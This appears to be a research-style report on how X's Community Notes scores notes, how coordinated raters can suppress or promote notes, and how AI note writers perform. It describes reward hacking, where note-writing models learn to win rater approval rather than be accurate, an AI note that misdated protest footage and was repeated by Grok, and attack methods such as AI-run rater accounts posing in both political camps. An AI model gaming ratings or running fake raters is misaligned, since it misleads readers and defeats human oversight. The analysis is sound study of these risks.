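- **i_u** is one rater's leniency. Someone who marks almost everything helpful has a high value, so their approval counts for less.
- **i_n** is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have accounted for leniency and viewpoint. This value largely decides the note's status.
- **f_u** is the rater's viewpoint, given as a position on a line with zero in the middle.
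- **f_n** is the note's position on the same line.

The formula predicts a higher rating when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, because f_u × f_n is then positive, and a lower one when they are on opposite sides. It can therefore attribute a partisan note's high ratings from its own side to shared viewpoint, so those ratings raise i_n less.

The software calculates these positions from ratings alone, but they correspond to political divisions. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analyzed 1.9 million notes. About 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of the notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other. In each of the 13 countries they examined, the line matched the main political divide among X users.

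The software finds the values by regularized least squares, which means making this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of the squares of μ, i_u and i_n) + 0.03 × (sum of the squares of f_u and f_n)

The first part measures how badly the formula predicts the ratings. The other two are penalties that keep the values near zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the software explains a note's popularity by viewpoint where it can. The software counts only notes with at least five ratings and raters who have given at least ten.

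In the 2022 version, a note becomes Helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Anything in between stays at Needs More Ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the current version also requires the absolute value of f_n to be below 0.5. A note that leans too far to one side therefore does not become Helpful, even if i_n is high enough.

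The software runs this calculation twice. After the first run, it removes raters whose early ratings matched the notes' provisional statuses less than 66% of the time, along with people who wrote too many unhelpful notes. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They reduce the influence of careless or malicious raters, but also of honest raters who often disagree with the outcome.

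### A worked example

Suppose someone proposes a false note on the county's accurate post, claiming that the polls close at 6 p.m. For simplicity, ignore the penalties and assume every rater has average leniency (i_u = 0). Let μ be 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues use from X's data. The raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

If everyone in the first camp rates the note helpful and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful, the values must satisfy two equations:

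0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.17 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding them gives i_n = 0.33, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.5. The note fails both tests. Other combinations of ratings give different results:

| Average rating, first camp | Average rating, second camp | i_n | f_n | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Needs More Ratings |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.25 | Helpful |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | Helpful |
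| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | Not Helpful |

In the second row, either half of the opposing camp now supports the note, or the attacker has placed enough accounts in that camp to supply half of its ratings.

In this simplified setting, i_n is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.17, so each camp counts equally whatever its size. If 990 people in the first camp rate the note helpful and ten in the second rate it unhelpful, 99% of the raters approve, and the old 84% rule would have displayed the note. But i_n is still 0.33, and it would stay the same if another thousand people in the first camp rated the note helpful.

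The penalties matter most when only one camp has rated a note. Without them, any values of i_n and f_n that add up to 0.83 would predict the ratings equally well, so the software could not separate how helpful the note is from how well it suits that camp's views. With the penalties, and with the raters' own values held fixed, the best fit is an i_n of about 0.14 and an f_n of about 0.69. The note stays hidden until people in the other camp support it.

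### What an attacker has to change

The formula measures whether both camps approve of a note, not whether the note is true. Accuracy helps only if raters notice and reward it, so an accurate note can fail if one camp rejects it. The false note about polling hours would pass if it persuaded both camps.

To get a false note displayed, an attacker therefore has to persuade people or control accounts in both camps. The number of people or accounts needed depends on how far apart the camps are. In the example, with the first camp unanimous, the note passes once about 15% of the second camp's ratings are helpful. If the camps were at +0.5 and −0.5, the same ratings would make f_n twice as large, and more than half of the second camp's ratings would have to be helpful.

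An attacker needs to influence only one camp to suppress an accurate note. Suppose 80% of the raters in each camp find a note helpful and the rest do not, so i_n is 0.63. If ten people in the second camp have rated the note, 14 hostile accounts with the same apparent viewpoint would cut that camp's approval to a third. That would bring i_n just below 0.4, and the note would lose its Helpful status.

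These numbers illustrate the formula but don't estimate what an attack would take, because X's real calculation includes the penalties and other checks. A new account also can't join a camp until it has a rating history.

### Later changes and a second kind of disagreement

X has added to the method since 2022. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists extra models for particular topics and groups of users, a minimum margin of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones, and filters based on the reasons raters tick. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine scores after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

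The basic formula still matches most of X's clear decisions. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted it to X's public ratings and found that, 99.3% of the time, a randomly chosen note that X had displayed had a higher i_n than a randomly chosen note it had marked Not Helpful. The figure fell to 88% when they compared displayed notes with all others, including those with the status Needs More Ratings.

All of X's models place each rater on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by giving every rater and note a position on a second line. This improved predictions of held-back ratings, while a third line added almost nothing. The second line most strongly separated notes about COVID and Ukraine from notes on other subjects. The researchers interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, but this is a guess because they did not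 survey raters about trust.

The second line of disagreement is closely linked to which notes X displays. The researchers looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had displayed 71.5% of those that also barely divided raters along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most along it.

If the formula measured two divides between raters, the number of these notes shown would depend on how X combined them. If X required agreement across both divides, it would show fewer notes, and an attacker would probably need accounts in more groups. If X accepted agreement across either one, it would show more notes, but an attacker could fake agreement across whichever divide was easier.

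Some notes fail because too few people rate them. Notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X displayed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek display rate to 11.7%. Adding Greek-speaking raters would probably help these notes more than changing the formula.

### The cost on contested subjects

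Requiring agreement works best when people have no political reason to disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the share of notes that reached Helpful status around four elections, from a month before each vote to a week after it:

| Election | Election-related notes | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
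| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern in data from June 2026. X had displayed 27.2% of notes about scams, 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% about immigration. They sorted notes by mostly English keywords, so these shares are approximate.

Part of the gap may reflect lower quality, since people who feel strongly about an election may write more argumentative or poorly sourced notes. Neither study checked whether the hidden notes were accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that X had unsuccessfully sued, checked a smaller sample in 2024. It found accurate notes that X had not displayed on 209 of 283 misleading posts about the US elections (74%), according to ABC News' *Report says crowd-sourced fact checks on X fail to address flood* (2024).

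The problem continued through the 2026 midterms. On October 19, NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts that repeated claims it had already debunked. By the next day, 176 of them (93.1%) still had no visible note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The percentage is a share of posts, many of which could repeat the same claim.

One of these posts presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud in favor of Democrats. A judge had ordered the extension because a new rule had confused voters about where to vote. The post stayed up without a note for more than seven months and drew over 270,000 views. A doctored image of a pro-Trump billboard, shared by a liberal user, also got no note. A note did appear on a post claiming that 30 people in San Diego had illegally registered to vote from mailboxes at a UPS store.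 It explained that the addresses belonged to homes in the same development.

NewsGuard's figure shows how often readers saw no correction, but it does not measure how often the scoring formula hid one. Some of the 176 posts may have had no proposed notes, or notes with too few ratings. The figure also covers only claims that NewsGuard chose to track.

### The Los Angeles mayoral rumor

A case from June 2026 gives better evidence about the scoring itself, because contributors wrote dozens of accurate notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, posts on X claimed the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had added votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added votes for Pratt's group, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes,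 more than either of his main rivals. The Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly refuted the claim, and many cited the county's results page or other vote data. None of the 60 had reached Helpful status by June 10, when she downloaded the data.

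Nearly all of the notes had enough ratings, but raters disagreed on them, according to NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that separates such notes from those with too few ratings. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check. The first row of the worked example shows how this could happen. If one camp rejects a note, even unanimous support from the other leaves i_n at 0.33.

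However, DiResta examined the notes and their status histories, not the individual ratings, so her data do not show which raters rejected the notes or whether those raters believed the rumor. A coordinated campaign against the notes could have produced the same result.

The scoring also kept false notes hidden. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the rumor was true. X's Collaborative Notes tool made a related mistake by confirming that the screenshot was real without checking what the screenshot meant. The tool later corrected its draft, and the mistaken versions were never shown to the public.

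### The case for requiring agreement

X defends the high bar. Coleman told ABC News in 2024 that it keeps notes effective and maintains trust across perspectives, and that thousands of notes on elections and politics had cleared it that year. Wojcik and colleagues chose a high bar when they designed the formula because they considered it worse to show a poor note than to miss a good one, since poor notes could harm Twitter's users and its reputation.

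Their surveys give some support to this choice. In December 2021 they showed Twitter users misleading posts with or without notes. Notes selected by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. People in both parties also found the new method's notes more helpful, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats.

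The 41% may be too high, because the researchers also used this survey to choose between possible algorithms. In a larger survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans.

Displayed notes have also done well in independent tests of accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research in which displayed notes mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers, and other work in which people trusted notes more than fact-checkers' warnings. The accuracy tests cover only displayed notes, so their results are consistent with the finding that many accurate notes are not shown. They also don't rule out errors that both camps accept, which a later section covers.

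The 2022 change may have improved how contributors behave as well as which notes X displays. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, even among those active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The program was also growing at the time, so the new formula may not have caused either change.

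The same researchers asked ten people to judge 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance. The new method more clearly reduced coverage, giving a final status to a smaller share of notes than the 84% rule did.

ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of Community Notes data, concludes that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarizing subjects. Requiring less support from the opposing camp would not remove this conflict, because it would also make it easier for an attacker to get a note shown. DiResta supports Community Notes as an addition to professional fact-checking. A fact-checker can compare a claim about a vote count with the county's records and publish the result without waiting for both camps to agree.

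## Coordinated rating against cross-rater scoring

A group can hide a corrective note if its members rate it unhelpful. X publishes the ratings, but nobody can tell from them which raters were honest. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated raters with known motives and ran X's published scoring code on their ratings.

### Simulated attacks

Their main test had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as ratings are on X. The researchers assigned each note a true helpfulness and political lean, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They counted a note as helpful if its true values met the thresholds that X applies to estimated values. This let them compare the notes the algorithm published with those it should have published.

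The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. The suppression rate, the share of truly helpful notes that go unpublished, was roughly 30% to 40% under favorable conditions. In a smaller test, where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, it was 1.3%, so missing ratings probably cause most of these errors.

The researchers then made some raters hostile. These raters judged unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings on notes good enough to publish, swapping "helpful" and "unhelpful". In the first version of the attack, each hostile rater acted alone and targeted every good note. The suppression rate reached 100% when about 12% of raters were hostile and always reversed their ratings on good notes, or when more than 20% were hostile and did so about 70% of the time. The researchers ran each combination once, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

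In the second version, the hostile raters targeted only good notes that leaned to one side, as a group might do to keep corrections off its own party's posts. When they made up about 20% of raters, they hid every truly helpful note on the targeted side. The algorithm published around 1% of all targeted notes, down from around 20%, while notes on the other side were almost unaffected.

Divisions among the honest raters made the attack easier. The researchers varied how far apart the two camps were and whether people rated mostly their own side's notes, mostly the other side's, or notes from either side without preference. Depending on the combination, hostile raters needed to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

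X filters out raters who often disagree with the notes' provisional statuses. In the first attack, the filter caught most of the hostile raters while they were rare, but it failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because their ratings had by then changed the statuses that the filter checked raters against. If they had voted a good note down, the filter treated its supporters as unreliable. Against the coordinated attack, most of the raters it removed were honest, and switching it off made little difference to the error rates.

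Both attacks could also raise the pollution rate, the share of published notes that are not truly helpful, to 100%. They did this mainly by hiding helpful notes, as the share of unhelpful notes that got published barely changed in the simulations. For example, suppose the algorithm publishes 65 helpful notes and 35 unhelpful ones. If an attack hides the 65 helpful notes, the pollution rate rises from 35% to 100% even though no new unhelpful notes are published.

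The simulated attackers never tried to promote a false note, which would have required support from both camps, so the simulation does not prove that the algorithm can keep false notes out.

### Why thin margins matter

The two-camp example used earlier to explain the formula shows how a minority can hide a note. If both camps give a note an average rating of 0.65, its helpfulness value, i_n, is 0.65 − 0.17 = 0.48. That is only 0.08 above the threshold for Helpful status. If a quarter of one camp switches to a rating of 0, that camp's average falls to about 0.49:

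i_n = (0.65 + 0.49) ÷ 2 − 0.17 = 0.40

With camps of equal size, those people are about 12% of all raters. This matches the 12% in the simulation partly by coincidence, since the simulated notes varied in quality.

More popular notes are much harder to bring down:

| Average rating in both camps | i_n | Share of all raters who must switch to 0, all in one camp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 5% |
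| 0.65 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 37% |

An attacker can look for notes near the top of this table in X's public data. X releases ratings only after 48 hours, so an attacker outside X would have to guess the margin of a newer note.

### The influence of very active raters

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) uses real ratings instead of simulated ones, about 184 million from 1.3 million people between January 2021 and December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings. Where the researchers could identify the party of the post's author, the most active raters were also the most politically one-sided.

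The researchers removed the most active raters and ran X's code again. Without the top ten, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes (3.0%) lost that status, and 7,768 notes lost Not Helpful status. The researchers repeated this with larger groups, up to 10,000 raters. With 10,000 removed, only 69% of the notes rated Not Helpful in either the original run or the new one were rated Not Helpful in both.

Those 10,000 people are 0.77% of the 1.3 million raters. The paper gives their share as about 0.007% because the researchers printed fractions as percentages, which makes the effect look more extreme than it is. The result for the top ten is still striking, because ten people are only about 0.0008% of all raters.

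However, the experiment does not simulate an attack, because the researchers removed ratings and hostile raters would add them. It measures how sensitive the statuses are to missing ratings. The ten most active people may have been conscientious volunteers, and some notes may have lost their status only because they had too few ratings left. The researchers also allowed every old note to change status, whereas X normally freezes a note's status after two weeks. On the live platform, losing ten raters would therefore mainly affect recent notes.

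### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

Indicator found what it describes as possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 tweets by then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. The group wrote notes, sometimes identically worded, arguing that the tweets needed no correction, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets unhelpful.

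The 97% measures how consistently the group voted, not how often it succeeded. Indicator reports that an unusually high proportion of the notes the group targeted lost their Helpful status, although some remained visible. It does not know who ran the accounts, and it acknowledges that some of the group's objections were correct.

The identical texts and nearly uniform ratings are good evidence of coordination, but weaker evidence that the five accounts caused the losses. The accounts may have picked tweets whose notes were already contested, and other Conservative supporters may have voted the notes down independently. Accurate notes can also fail without any known campaign, as DiResta found with the Los Angeles mayoral rumor. A researcher could test the cause more directly by removing the five accounts' ratings, rerunning X's code and checking which notes would have stayed up.

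Five accounts could plausibly have changed the outcome for some notes. In the two-camp example, five new ratings of 0 from one camp would bring down a note averaging 0.65 if 15 or fewer people in that camp had already rated it.

Larger campaigns can recruit raters openly. Besides the Telegram appeal against the note on Jacqueline Kennedy, Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* documents at least 20 cases in which that channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes unhelpful. Real supporters who respond to such appeals may never have acted together before, so their rating histories might not reveal any coordination.

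### How many accounts an attack needs

Since 1.3 million people have rated at least one note, the simulation's 5% and 12% would correspond to 65,000 and about 156,000 accounts. An attacker who registered that many would probably attract attention.

But hiding one note takes far fewer ratings. The median note in the data that Andreou and Sirivianos studied had 37 ratings. Five more would make up 12% of the new total, and ten more would make up 21%. A group interested only in one county's polling hours could target just the notes on that subject.

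Such a small group could not disable the rater filter the way the simulated attackers did, because it couldn't change the statuses of thousands of other notes. Its members would have to maintain good rating records or avoid the filter some other way.

Community Notes' filter compares a person's ratings with the outcome only for notes that end up as Helpful or Not Helpful, according to *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's guide from September 2024. If hostile raters keep an accurate note at Needs More Ratings, their ratings of it don't count against them.

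To count toward a rater's record, a rating must also come within 48 hours of the note's creation and usually before the note gets its first final status. This rule stops people from building a good record by copying outcomes they already know. But later ratings still affect the note. Attackers could earn good records on easy notes and then vote down notes that X already displays, with little risk to those records. If a displayed note became Not Helpful within the 48 hours, their votes against it could even improve their records.

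X also doesn't apply the filter in the separate scoring models it runs for some topics, because filtering would leave them with too few ratings, according to Community Notes (2025).

### Safeguards in X's live system

Truong and colleagues tested the basic formula, the two thresholds and the rater filter. They didn't model the timing of ratings or the reasons raters select for their ratings, which some of X's other safeguards use. Their simulated system published about 20% of notes under normal conditions, while X displayed 8.3% in the period they cite. The live system could therefore be harder to manipulate, but it may also hide more good notes even when no one is attacking it. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), another study of manipulation, also leaves out safeguards such as detecting cliques, which are groups of people who rate together.

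X extended that detection in May 2025 to cover coordination between note writers and raters. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) quotes X's announcement that when the algorithm finds unusual correlations in ratings, it stops those ratings from helping a note become Helpful. That should make it harder for a group to promote its own notes.

The announcement does not mention ratings that push a note down. Social Media Today interprets the change more broadly, saying that coordinated ratings for or against a note now count as one person's rating. If that is right, the five British accounts would have counted as one, provided X had detected the coordination. X introduced the update almost a year after the UK election, so the case does not show whether the update works.

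Another safeguard delays notes so that they can gather more ratings. Since March 2025, X has waited at least 30 minutes before displaying any note that qualifies for Helpful status. If a statistical model predicts that a note will lose that status, the delay can last up to three hours. The model uses how raters from different viewpoint groups voted and, since a later update, whether ratings arrived in bursts. The main formula still determines the final status.

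The delay works best against an attacker who uses a burst of favorable ratings to rush a false note onto a post. It can also hold back accurate notes, and X calibrated the model to delay up to 60% of the notes that eventually keep their Helpful status. The model uses ratings of other notes on the same post, including how often people marked them as unnecessary, and a hostile group might exploit this to extend the delay on a correction. If a false post claims on election afternoon that the polls close at 6 p.m., a three-hour delay could make the correction useless.

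A rule X added in February 2025 also protects notes from a one-sided Not Helpful verdict by requiring at least three raters on each side of the viewpoint line and low approval on both sides. One camp can't trigger the rule alone, but six hostile accounts, three on each side, might trigger it on a note that few others had rated. More ratings could later reverse that status, but if the Community Writer had proposed the note, its own software might delete the note before then.

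Another check compares a note's score with its score among people X selects at random. Community Notes described it as a way to resist manipulation when a note is about to become Helpful but scores significantly lower among these raters. Members of a coordinated group can't choose to be in the random sample, though they can choose which notes to rate outside it. The announced check applies only to notes that are about to be displayed. X could use the same method against suppression by looking for hidden notes that score much higher in the random sample than among everyone else.

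These safeguards do more to stop raters from promoting bad notes than from hiding good ones. This fits the program's original preference for missing a good note over showing a bad one, but hiding good notes was the attack that worked best in the simulations. X has not published how many coordinated groups its checks catch or how many honest raters they wrongly affect.

### Weighting raters by their judgment

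The standard formula adjusts for raters' leniency and viewpoint but otherwise gives everyone who passes the filter equal influence over a note's helpfulness score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes estimating how well each person's ratings track the quality of notes, and giving more influence to people whose ratings track it well.

The researchers evaluated the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy. When they added simulated coordinated attacks to real data, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under the standard formula.

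An attacker could still build a good rating record and then misuse it on a few important notes. The new method would probably give that attacker more influence than they have now. The method looks most useful against people who always rate badly, like the hostile raters in the first simulated attack.

Truong and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes X displays on each political side, since a sudden drop on one side could reveal a campaign. But X's estimates of each note's lean became less accurate during their simulated attacks, so the monitoring would need another way to classify notes. It would also miss a campaign against notes about one county.

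### AI-run rater accounts

X lets language models write notes but reserves rating for people. Someone could break this rule by letting a model control an ordinary contributor account. A rating is a few clicks with no text, so software that detects AI writing would have nothing to examine. None of the campaigns described above is known to have used AI-run raters.

Language models would first change the number of ratings each account can give. The average rater in Nudo and colleagues' data gave about 140 ratings in almost five years, and a model could give that many in a day. The public data grew from about 133 million ratings in late June 2025 to about 184 million in early December, or roughly 320,000 a day. At that pace, 440 accounts giving 100 ratings a day each could supply 12% of all ratings. The estimate is rough because it compares totals from two studies that may have counted differently,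 but 440 is far below the 156,000 accounts that would make up 12% of raters.

Accounts that active would be conspicuous, and a limit on ratings would weaken them. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each person's activity or giving very active raters less weight. If X counted at most ten ratings per account each day, the same attack would need 4,400 accounts. The cap would also discard many ratings from the volunteers who now do most of the rating.

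AI could also help an attacker place accounts in both camps. Real partisans working together will usually end up on one side, because X infers viewpoints from past ratings. AI could use one set of accounts to rate notes as a typical conservative would and another to rate them as a typical liberal would. The attacker could then promote a false note more easily than human partisans can. If everyone in the first camp supported the false note on polling hours and 20 people in the second camp had rejected it, four accounts posing as members of the second camp would be enough in the simplified model. The attack would still have to get past the random sample and the search for coordinated raters.

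Different rating histories would also make the accounts harder to link. The five British accounts voted almost identically on the same tweets. AI-run accounts could instead rate mostly unrelated notes, disagree with one another, and act together on only a few targets, so each account would have only a few coordinated ratings among hundreds of ordinary ones. The group would still leave some pattern if it attacked often.

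AI does much less to help an attacker get accounts admitted. Contributors need a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent violations of X's rules. X's representative told Canadian lawmakers that it admits new contributors every week by a randomized process, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. An attacker therefore can't register a thousand accounts on election day and use them to rate notes that same day.

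These entry rules make a large attack harder but barely affect one the size of the British group, which would need five phone numbers and time to wait for admission. Attackers could avoid the wait by buying or borrowing accounts that X has already admitted. The rules also don't stop a genuine contributor, with a real phone number and years of honest ratings, from handing the account over to a model.

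## What human raters catch and how much they can check

Honest raters can misjudge a note or never get to it. They might believe a false note about polling hours because it reads well and cites an official-looking page. An accurate note might stay hidden because only six people rated it. Recruiting more raters would help the accurate note, but the new raters might believe the false one too.

### Notes written to win approval

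Li and colleagues warned about "helpfulness hacking," in which an AI note writer learns to persuade raters instead of being accurate. This can happen without an attacker, because a model that learns from ratings gets the same reward for a correct note as for one that only looks correct to raters.

Suppose a county's polls close at 8 p.m. except at one site, which closes at 7. Suppose also that a careful note mentioning the exception persuades 60% of raters, while a shorter note giving 8 p.m. for the whole county persuades 75%. Training on these ratings would push the model toward the shorter note, which is wrong for anyone who votes at that site. Li and colleagues expect the risk to grow as models improve, because a stronger model can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

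The Community Writer is exposed to this risk because its training and several of its filters favor notes that raters are likely to approve. Miller and colleagues evaluated the system by measuring Helpful notes, views, speed and ratings used, but did not check whether the notes were accurate.

Raters may not look closely enough at claims that are hard to check. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites research suggesting that people are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research and refute.

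### AI notes compared with human notes

Two studies compared how raters treated AI-written and human-written notes. Purnell covered the whole program from September 2025 to March 2026, with 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts and 392,451 from humans. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested one AI note writer they had built. It proposed 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

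| | Purnell, AI | Purnell, human | Li and Bakker, AI | Li and Bakker, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that reached Helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes that became Not Helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Critical raters who ticked "incorrect" | 31.9% | 31.6% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Critical raters who ticked "note not needed" | 50.6% | 42.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critical raters who ticked "argumentative or biased" | 21.2% | 33.3% | 15.4% | 22.3% |

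The reasons are comparable only within each study, because Li and Bakker also counted people who chose "somewhat helpful" and averaged the results by post.

AI notes reached Helpful status twice as often as human notes in Purnell's data but less often in Li and Bakker's. Much of the difference between the two results comes from which posts the notes were on. Purnell compared all notes, so his human total includes notes on posts that few people cared about. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, and they can discard weak drafts. The human total also includes notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which AI writers cannot submit. These made up 17.6% of human notes, but even if none of them reached Helpful status, leaving them out would raise the human rate only to about 10.9%.

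Li and Bakker removed this advantage by comparing notes on the same posts, but the human writers had a head start because the AI writer could respond only after enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Across the study, human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes received a median of 22. The penalties in X's scoring formula hold down the scores of notes with few ratings.

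To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher than human notes, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

The AI advantage also depended on raters' politics. On the 0-to-1 scale, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This gap matters because cross-rater scoring needs support from both sides.

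In both studies, critical raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones. They complained less often that AI notes were biased and more often that they were unnecessary. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer sometimes took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them. AI notes therefore seem to do better mainly because of their neutral wording and good sources, and neither study gives evidence that they contain fewer errors.

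### Approval is not accuracy

A rater who ticks "incorrect" on a note is giving an opinion, so measuring accuracy requires someone to check notes against evidence without relying on the ratings.

The best-known check is a 2024 study, cited by both Miller and colleagues and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. But the study covered only one subject, and people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers.

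Other checks suggest a higher error rate. *CommunityFact* (2026) turned Helpful notes into true-or-false labels for individual claims. The labels matched the researchers' factual judgments 90.3% of the time. Some mismatches arose because the researchers had reworded a claim or the facts were open to more than one reading, so the notes were not necessarily wrong in the other 9.7%.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used a language model to check health notes that raters had found helpful, and the model disagreed with the raters about whether 14.0% of them were correct. Two human experts then examined 89 notes that the model considered relevant but incorrect. The common problems were claims that the cited source did not support, distorted readings of a source and overstated conclusions. The researchers suspect that raters often reward fluent writing over factual care. However, the 14.0% measures only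 disagreement, and the model could have been wrong.

None of these checks reports a separate accuracy rate for AI-written notes on X, and there appears to be no published independent audit of them. If the 97% figure held for AI notes, about four of the roughly 130 Helpful notes the Community Writer produced each day in June 2026 would have been inaccurate. An audit of 400 randomly chosen notes could estimate an error rate of about 3% to within two percentage points. The auditors should not know who wrote each note, and should also check a sample of hidden notes for accurate corrections that raters missed.

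Approval can also be temporary. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear. Some of these notes may have been wrong, and others may have been accurate but disliked by later raters. An inaccurate note can mislead many readers before it disappears.

Professional fact-checkers who took part in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) saw AI notes as a way to work faster but worried about factual errors. They proposed combining community notes with professional oversight. Professionals could not review every note but could check a random sample and the most-viewed notes.

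### The "No Kings" note

Raters can keep a false note off a post, but they can't stop it from becoming public. An AI-written note that misdated MSNBC's footage of the Boston "No Kings" protest linked to three pages about protests in 2017. None of the pages supported the claim about the footage, according to a BBC Verify report quoted by The Alaska Current (2025).

People shared screenshots of the unapproved note as proof that MSNBC had misled its viewers. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) reproduces one such post, whose screenshot includes the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". The claim spread despite this warning. Jacobson and Tuquero confirmed in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* (2025) that the footage was real. Four television stations in the Boston area and one in New Hampshire had broadcast similar views of the protest.

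Grok also repeated the false claim several times, and BBC Verify concluded that it had apparently taken the claim from the note. One model's error therefore reached the public through another model, even though human raters had not approved the note.

Zesty Walnut Grackle, the account that proposed the note, had the most Helpful notes in Indicator's early tally. An account's strong record therefore does not guarantee that any single note is good.

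An attacker could use the same route deliberately. They would need an AI note writer to propose the false note and a contributor account to take the screenshot. Faking a screenshot would be easier, but contributors could look up a real note to confirm it exists. X could reduce the risk by preventing Grok from treating unapproved notes as evidence, and by checking whether a note's sources support it before showing it to raters.

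### Admission tests

X tests new AI note writers before their notes reach raters, but it does not test whether the notes are true. Miller and colleagues describe three checks on a writer's 50 most recent practice notes:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that load.
- A classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them.
- A small model called ClaimOpinion scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the bottom fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

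A writer can therefore pass with two notes whose links don't load, one abusive note and 15 notes that score worse than almost anything raters have approved. A false note about polling hours would count in the writer's favor if it were calmly worded and linked to a working page. The Boston note's links could have passed too, because the test checks only whether a page loads.

X's interface also lets developers get a ClaimOpinion score for a draft before they submit it, so an attacker can keep rewording a false note until it scores well. An attacker can also write honest practice notes and start lying once admitted.

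Few writers fail the tests, which mainly keep out broken or careless software. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the process by June 2026, 13 never submitted 50 notes and five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 15 passed but never proposed a note to raters. Miller and colleagues report no failures due to links or abusive language.

### The quota

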